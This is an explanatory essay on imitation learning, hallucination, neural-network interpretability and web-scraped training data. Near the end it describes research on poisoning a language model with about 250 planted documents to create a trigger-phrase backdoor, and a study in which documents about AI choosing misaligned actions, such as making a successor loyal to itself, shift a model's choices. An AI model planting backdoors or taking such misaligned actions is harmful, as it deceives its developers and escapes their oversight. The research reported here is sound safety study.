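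$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts out giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, tries one and wins nothing. Its confidence in that machine should fall to about 8%. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its confidence rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one, which outweighs the evidence from the loss. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the model with this error mostly stayed with a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as its own, it was mostly playing the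 best machine by the end of all three runs.

The remedy, as in DAgger, is to ask the expert what she would do in the situations the learner reaches. More recordings or a larger network would not replace her answers, because the recordings don't show which of her choices depended on hidden information. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem when the expert uses such information.

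They also explain that the problem is negligible when the learner's observations reveal what the expert knew. If the box were made of glass, for example, the learner could see inside and the problem would disappear.

Written text often omits what its author knew. Someone who writes down a person's date of birth has usually looked it up or remembers it, but the page contains only the date. A model that copies such pages learns to answer a question about a birthday with a date, stated confidently. It can learn this form of answer from any page that gives a birthday, even though it can learn a particular person's date only from text that contains it.

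### Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training data is true.

Their proof uses the language model as a judge. If the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, the judge calls the statement valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. The test consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random false ones. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate, the model's rate of false output satisfies

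$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often high-probability statements occur in the training distribution and how often the model produces them. For birthdays, the fraction is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model has never seen someone's birthday, the judge can do no better than chance. Its error rate is then about one half, so nearly all the model's statements about such birthdays will be false.

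The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often a pretrained model will invent facts. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts a correction for the size of the dataset. In this example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

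A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". But pretraining rewards it for admitting ignorance only as often as the people who wrote its training text did, and they often knew more than the model does. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model that never makes such errors must be poorly calibrated, and that the usual training loss pushes $\delta$, their measure of miscalibration, towards zero.

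The theory covers only some of what people call hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 proof extends, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

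Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Later training reduces invented facts, but developers also train for high scores on tests. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one earned one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure. The researchers want tests to state such penalties in their instructions.

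### Copying a stronger model

A weaker model can also learn by training on a stronger model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much ability this transfers. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

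On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Asked how two kinds of learning algorithm differ, one copy gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT would, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

Every example in the training data demonstrates the style, but any one fact appears in few or none. The dataset was also about a thousand times smaller than a model's pretraining data, and Gudibande and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect so little data to make up for a weaker base model. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding conversations.

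Imitation worked much better when the task was narrow. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of a test about Wikipedia topics. A model trained on these to imitate ChatGPT quickly approached its accuracy on the test. The study therefore shows that training on a modest set of general conversations copies little of ChatGPT's ability, not that the ability can't be copied.

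These were small models by current standards. The success of AI-made demonstrations in *CAPEX*, a narrow case from robotics, fits the more encouraging result.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them if it leaves out their mistakes. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a network only to predict moves in recorded games, and it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. To get this result, they had to make the network choose its most probable moves more often than the players did.

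A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls this. The network raises the probability of each move to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ it plays moves as often as the players did, and as $T$ approaches zero it always plays the most common move.

Suppose that players find the best move in a position 40% of the time. In one case, their mistakes are spread evenly over six other moves, at 10% each. In the other, they all fall for the same trap, so one bad move gets the whole 60%. For a network that has learned these frequencies exactly, the chance of playing the best move is:

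| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

Players who make independent mistakes tend to choose different wrong moves, so no wrong move becomes as common as the right one. The network in effect takes a vote among the players in each position, and the result can be better than any single player's choice. But voting makes a shared mistake worse, because the most common move is then the wrong one.

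A vote also can't supply knowledge that nobody recorded. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, lowering the temperature may make a model give the same date every time, but that date is no more likely to be right. Likewise, a vote can't select a brilliant move that no player ever considered.

A learner that can practise is less restricted. Two of the methods that Tagor and colleagues tested let the robot try the maze itself, while still taking their objective from the demonstrations. One gives a reward of 1 for each recorded step of the expert and 0 for each of the robot's own, then uses reinforcement learning. It reached the goal in 90.7% of attempts in the medium maze, compared with the expert's 87.6%. The other method reached the goal in 58.9% of attempts in the large maze, compared with the expert's 55.9%, a difference within the sampling error.

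## Why the trained network is hard to inspect

People call a neural network a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain how it gets from one to the other. The developer can read every number inside the network, but nothing labels what each number means. Many companies also keep their models' weights secret, though publishing the weights would not make them easier to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain how networks work internally, traces the problem to training, where developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

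Someone inspecting a trained network may want to know what steps turn a camera image into a steering direction. They may also want to know the network's goal, meaning what it would still try to bring about if circumstances changed, or why it gave one particular answer, such as a sharp left turn at a bend. Answering one of these questions does not guarantee an answer to the others. When Pomerleau examined ALVINN's hidden units, he found out why the van swerved on the way back along the dirt track. He did not find out how all 4,950 connections worked together, and the network may have had no goal at all.

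ALVINN was also tiny. A language model with 35 billion weights has about seven million times as many.

### What copying leaves open

Two networks that give the same probabilities to the recorded actions get the same behaviour cloning loss, whatever happens inside them. For example, suppose a van should turn right by an amount proportional to $r - l$, where $l$ and $r$ are its distances from the left and right edges of the road. One network might have a hidden unit for each distance and subtract $l$ from $r$. Another might have a unit for how far the van is off centre, $r - l$, and a unit for the width of the road, $r + l$, and use only the off-centre unit to steer.

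These networks steer identically on every possible road, so no recording could distinguish them. But someone who inspected their hidden units would describe one as tracking the road's two edges and the other as tracking its middle. Other networks, such as the policies that followed the ditch or braked when the dashboard light came on, agree only on the recordings. The training procedure favours some of these solutions, but nobody chooses which, and the final loss doesn't show which they are.

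The training data does even less to determine the policy's aim. If a driver takes the same route to the office every day, a policy that heads for the office and a policy that makes the familiar turns in order will match her recordings equally well. The two behave differently only when roadworks close a street. The recordings also don't include her reasons, so they can't be used to check an explanation of any single turn.

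Deep networks that learn by methods other than imitation are opaque too. A Go network that learned only by playing against itself consists of unlabelled numbers, just like one that learned from human games, and a network that sorts photographs into categories is no easier to read. These networks are all hard to inspect because an automatic procedure sets a very large number of weights.

Imitation also makes inspection harder because there is no written objective to read. With reinforcement learning, a reader can at least examine the reward function or other scoring rule, even though the trained network may end up pursuing something else. Millions of people with different purposes wrote the text used to train language models, so there may not be a single aim to find.

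### More concepts than neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. The obvious place to start is the neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this is strong. They can run thousands of images or texts through the network, collect those that make a neuron fire and look for what these have in common.

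The inputs that activated a neuron often seemed to have nothing in common. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation across several neurons, instead of a separate neuron for each concept. Each pattern is a direction in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The AI company Anthropic calls these directions features in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes much of its interpretability research.

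Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a driving network has to represent five things, and spaces their directions evenly around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cyclist | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Bridge | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tunnel | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Stop sign | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the concept's row and adds the two products. If there is only a ditch ahead, the ditch scores 1, the cyclist and the stop sign score 0.31, and the bridge and the tunnel score −0.81. A layer that ignores every score below 0.5 correctly detects only the ditch, and the same method works for each of the other concepts when it appears alone.

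Problems arise when two concepts appear together. For a ditch beside a bridge, the activations add up to 0.19 for neuron A and 0.59 for neuron B. The ditch and the bridge then score only 0.19 each, while the cyclist scores 0.62, so the network detects a cyclist who isn't there and misses the ditch and the bridge. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes the same kind of confusion, in which a dog and a heart together look like an apple.

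Such collisions matter little if each concept is rare. If each of the five appears independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in about 0.1% of images, compared with 47% if each appears in 30%. Directions can also overlap less in larger layers. The overlap between neighbouring directions in the table is 0.31, whereas for two random directions among 512 neurons it is typically about 0.04.

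Neuron B would mislead a person inspecting this network. It fires strongly for cyclists and fairly strongly for bridges, but only because the directions for those two concepts happen to be close together. The network could have arranged the concepts in another order around the circle and worked about as well, so this combination doesn't show how the network drives. Under superposition, each concept corresponds to a direction rather than a neuron, and researchers have to find the directions before they can interpret the network.

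### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes the activations of one layer, written as a vector $x$, and rebuilds them from a long list of candidate features, using as few as possible at a time:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i) \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

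Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, a unit vector. Training sets the directions, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$. The loss combines the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations, with a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

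The method attracted wide attention in October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer language model. The method split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Anthropic soon applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

The loss favours short descriptions, even when they are wrong. In the driving example, the autoencoder could correctly describe the ditch beside the bridge with two features of strength 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also describe the same activations exactly with a cyclist feature of strength 0.62, at a penalty of $0.62\lambda$, so training favours that description even though there is no cyclist. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the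 loss is lowest at a strength of $1 - \lambda/2$.

A more serious failure is absorption. Every poodle is a dog, so an ideal description of a poodle would use a dog feature and a poodle feature. If these have strength 1 and point in perpendicular directions, their total penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "dog" feature that fires for every breed except poodles. In a safety monitor, a deception feature with a similar gap would look reliable in most tests but miss one kind of deception completely.

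Barez and colleagues list absorption among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never fire, duplicate one another, or change when researchers repeat the training from different random starting weights. If two runs on the same model produce different lists of features, researchers cannot assume that either is simply the model's own concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that teams mapping the same model got different results. It adds that a feature labeled "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

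Readable features can also be an artefact of the data. An autoencoder can find them even in an untrained language model with random weights, because the text itself has structure. Finding readable features is therefore not enough to show that the network learned to compute with them.

Practical results have been disappointing too. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts in language models and using them to steer the models. This removes one of the main reasons for trusting the features, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless.

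### Tracing a computation

A list of features describes what a network represents, not what it does with it. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin", or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Circuit tracing tries to tell such routes apart. Language models are built from blocks of neurons, called MLPs, and attention, which carries information from one word to another. The best-known form of circuit tracing works roughly as follows:

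1. Train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like an autoencoder, it uses a few features at a time, but it predicts what the MLPs will output from what they receive.
2. Run one prompt through the model and note which features are active. Hold the attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the real one.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph.
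4. Suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

If the graph has a "Texas" feature, swapping it for a "California" feature should change the answer to Sacramento. This test is the most valuable part of the method because it acts on the original model.

*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how large the replacement can be. Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Its transcoder had 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, giving 16 features for every MLP neuron in the model.

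The graph explains one answer to one prompt. It doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, because the method holds attention fixed. It also doesn't explain the parts of the computation that the corrections stand for. The replacement raises the same difficulty as imitation, because researchers train it to match the MLPs' outputs, and it could do that through a different computation.

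Tests on the original model can give conflicting answers about whether a neuron matters. A researcher can set the neuron's activation to zero or replace it with its activation on another, randomly chosen text. Suppose the activation is always close to 5 and later layers depend on this. Setting it to zero makes the model perform much worse, so the neuron looks essential, but replacing it changes almost nothing, so the neuron looks irrelevant. Both results are correct because later layers depend on the neuron's usual activation, even though that activation carries no information about the text.

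*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that these two tests disagreed completely about the same neurons in a real model. It also cites earlier findings that other parts of a network can take over when researchers switch one part off. If either of two components can do a job alone, switching off only one has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

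The dispute is partly about what would count as success. Researchers have no list of a model's true features to check their results against, and they don't agree on what a feature is. They can easily treat a plausible label for a feature as a finding when it is only a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for the field to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong.

### The case for reading neurons directly

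In 2026, several researchers went back to analyzing models in terms of their neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They could therefore trace circuits through the model's own neurons without training a replacement for them.

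In October, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the original examples of superposition, and that most neurons have one main job that people can understand. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped establish the view he rejects.

His best-known example is the neuron that fired for cats and cars. He looked again at the images and concluded that it detects V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

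The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has several for different kinds of car. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had many neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

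Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

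His main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

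*Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI examined GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and could interpret only about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that he has now returned to the same model with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

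Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing it with 90%, because the first two figures are for the same model, but the tools and the standard for a successful interpretation still differ. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the reactions, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Even if the 70% figure is right, about 92,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL have no single main meaning.

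Looking for a common theme after seeing the examples can also mislead. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both turned out to contain words with "pr". This is a convincing discovery, but a patient reader can find a theme in many random collections. The stronger test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do on new text.

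Goodfire ran such tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Given a description, another AI model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely comes close to matching the description.

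In a harder test, the researchers simulated a neuron by using its description to estimate its strong activations token by token, then replaced the real values with these estimates. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the estimates undid 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

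Tigges and colleagues also found that most of the activity in their model matters little on average. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes.

Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covers both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron in a language model always adds the same vector, scaled by a positive or negative amount that varies, to the running total that passes from layer to layer.

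One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

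### Objections to the new readings

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look to him as if they have more than one meaning. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His deeper objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times report, his deliberately absurd example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, plus larger groups, and researchers could label every neuron correctly without knowing what the combinations do.

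Cammarata's partial answer is that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the part that matters for deception. He expects each part that is understood to help explain the others, as each solved clue in a crossword limits the answers to the rest. Nobody has yet understood a whole language model this way, so his answer remains a prediction.

The evidence that few neurons matter at a time has also been disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. Explaining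 a single prediction therefore involves examining more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is clearer.

The same post examines how much Goodfire's 92.2% depends on how the neurons were counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. Including that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, lowers the share needed to 12%. This is a first post by little-known authors, who have not yet published their planned test of the 90% figure, but its measurements are simple enough for others to repeat.

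Rare behaviour can also change a lot while average loss rises only slightly. If a model does something harmful in one text out of 10,000, the weak activations behind it could vanish without noticeably affecting the average. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. Predicting a neuron's activity well on ordinary text doesn't show that a description will work in those situations. The same post notes that nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

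Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to wait for outside replications, but not to dismiss the findings. The findings of Arora and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap already make it hard to argue that neurons are generally unreadable, but they do not confirm the 90% figure, because neither group measured the same thing.

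### What one can establish by looking inside

Inspection can already reveal things that a model's answers don't show. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which the models' failure to answer questions would not have revealed.

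Neurons were less impressive at detecting harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already has examples of what she is looking for may do better with a classifier, even though it doesn't show her how the model works.

Researchers can often find internal steps that contributed to a particular answer and show that changing those steps changes the answer. This is good evidence that the steps matter, but not that they are the only ones that do or that the model will take them next time. Nobody has a complete account of how a whole language model computes. A positive finding is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to find anything, because a harmful mechanism could be in a neuron nobody has explained or a combination nobody has tested.

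A model's aims are the hardest part of it to inspect. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a crime novel, so a neuron that fires for deception does not show that the model is deceiving anyone. To identify an aim, a researcher would have to show how the representation affects the model's choices across many situations, including some that have not yet occurred. Without a written objective to compare with her findings, she would also have to decide what the model was supposed to aim at. The training data, unlike the network's internal representations, are in a form that people can read.

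## What web-scraped training data contains and what reading it can show

Someone who can't interpret a neural network may still be able to read the text it learned from. Language models learn mostly from web pages, and a few developers publish all of their training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each step from web crawl to finished training set for a family of open models. The finished set has 5.93 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150,000 working years to read it all.

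### From crawl to training set

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects automatically. The Olmo developers took 104 of its releases, up to the end of 2024, extracted the text from each page and filtered the result:

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Formatting code | 252.6 billion |
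| Rule-based filters | Spam, adult sites, text not in English, pages that are very short, very long or repetitive | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only in details such as the header | 9.8 billion |
| Passage deduplication | Long passages that occur more than once | 9.7 billion |

Fewer than 4% of the documents remain. Duplicates matter because the training loss is a sum over all documents, so a page with a thousand copies would count a thousand times.

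A small classifier then scores each page for quality. It was trained to distinguish a sample of ordinary web text from examples of good text, which were explanations from a Reddit forum and several collections of chatbot conversations with machine-written answers. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, not that it is true. Different filters can also give conflicting results. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes another web dataset, reports that the usual rule-based filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier had rated highly.

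The last step is mixing. The Olmo developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which proportions would give the best scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The chosen proportions greatly increased the share of science and software. The developers also repeated the best pages. In one example from the report, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are left out. The final mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 6.9% computer code. Most of the rest is mathematical text, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

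### Disclosure, consent and copyright

Few developers publish this much. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model in the same family, observed that even developers who release a model's weights often withhold its pretraining data or describe it in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it.

The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for general-purpose models. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text they scraped themselves, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper could learn from the summary that its site was a major source, but the summary does not list individual pages, so nobody could use it to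 check what a model's training data contained on a given subject.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. The Olmo developers obeyed these files when they collected academic PDFs and did not bypass paywalls. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of about 14,000 web domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that such requests had multiplied within a year. The requests covered at least 5% of the text in C4, an older web dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A new restriction does not by itself remove pages from existing crawls.

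Whether training on copyrighted text is legal depends on the country and on how the developer got the text. After authors sued Anthropic, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement leaves open whether training is fair use.

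### Imitating many kinds of author

A web dataset includes medical guidelines and miracle cures, working and broken programs, racist tirades, novels narrated by murderers, and text written by earlier language models. Training with the next-token loss teaches a model to imitate all of this text, even when a page is clearly a joke or a warning.

If each page has one kind of author, $k$, the model that minimises the loss predicts the next token as follows:

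$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_k P(k \mid x_{<i})\,P_k(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The first factor in each term is the probability that an author of kind $k$ wrote the text so far. The second is the probability that such an author would continue with $x_i$. The model's prediction is therefore an average over kinds of author, weighted by how well each kind fits the text so far.

Suppose that medical sites and general forums discuss whether antibiotics cure flu equally often, and that the medical sites are wrong 1% of the time and the forums 30%. A perfect imitator would be wrong 15.5% of the time. If the question contained spelling mistakes that are four times as common on forums, the imitator would be wrong 24.2% of the time, because it would more often answer as a forum user would. If the developers included each medical page seven times in the training data, the error rate on the correctly spelled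 question would fall to 4.6%.

The filters and the data mix therefore do part of what a reward function would do, since they determine which authors influence the model more. But they work on whole pages and rough signs of quality, so a well-written falsehood can pass. A model also needs some of the bad text, because without examples of fraud or insults it would be worse at recognising them.

A person who reads the training data can get some idea of what a model will learn. They can search for a subject, count how many pages contain an error about it, and predict that the model will sometimes repeat the error. Four lines of experiment test the limits of such predictions.

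### A few hundred documents among billions

The most obvious difficulty is finding the text that matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. They chose a harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears and behave normally otherwise.

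Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

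That is roughly one planted document per billion tokens, so the reader above would come across one about every 26 working years. She could search instead, but she would have to know what to look for. Testing the finished model would probably not help either, because it behaves normally until the phrase appears.

The experiment does not show that an outsider could do this to a commercial model. The planted documents went straight into the training set, without passing through filters like those Olmo's developers use. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, or whether more complicated behaviours would need more documents.

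### Text about AI

A reader could more easily find text on a popular subject, such as AI. The web contains many stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and research papers that warn of the same things. A model that learns to continue a conversation as "an AI assistant" might imitate the AIs described in this material. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, such as deceiving users or seeking power.

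Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web data. For the second, they replaced most discussion of AI with other text, which affected 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

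They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written documents to match some of the scenarios but not others. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
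|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered data contained almost nothing about such choices. The model also improved on scenarios that had no matching documents, which suggests that it did not simply memorise answers.

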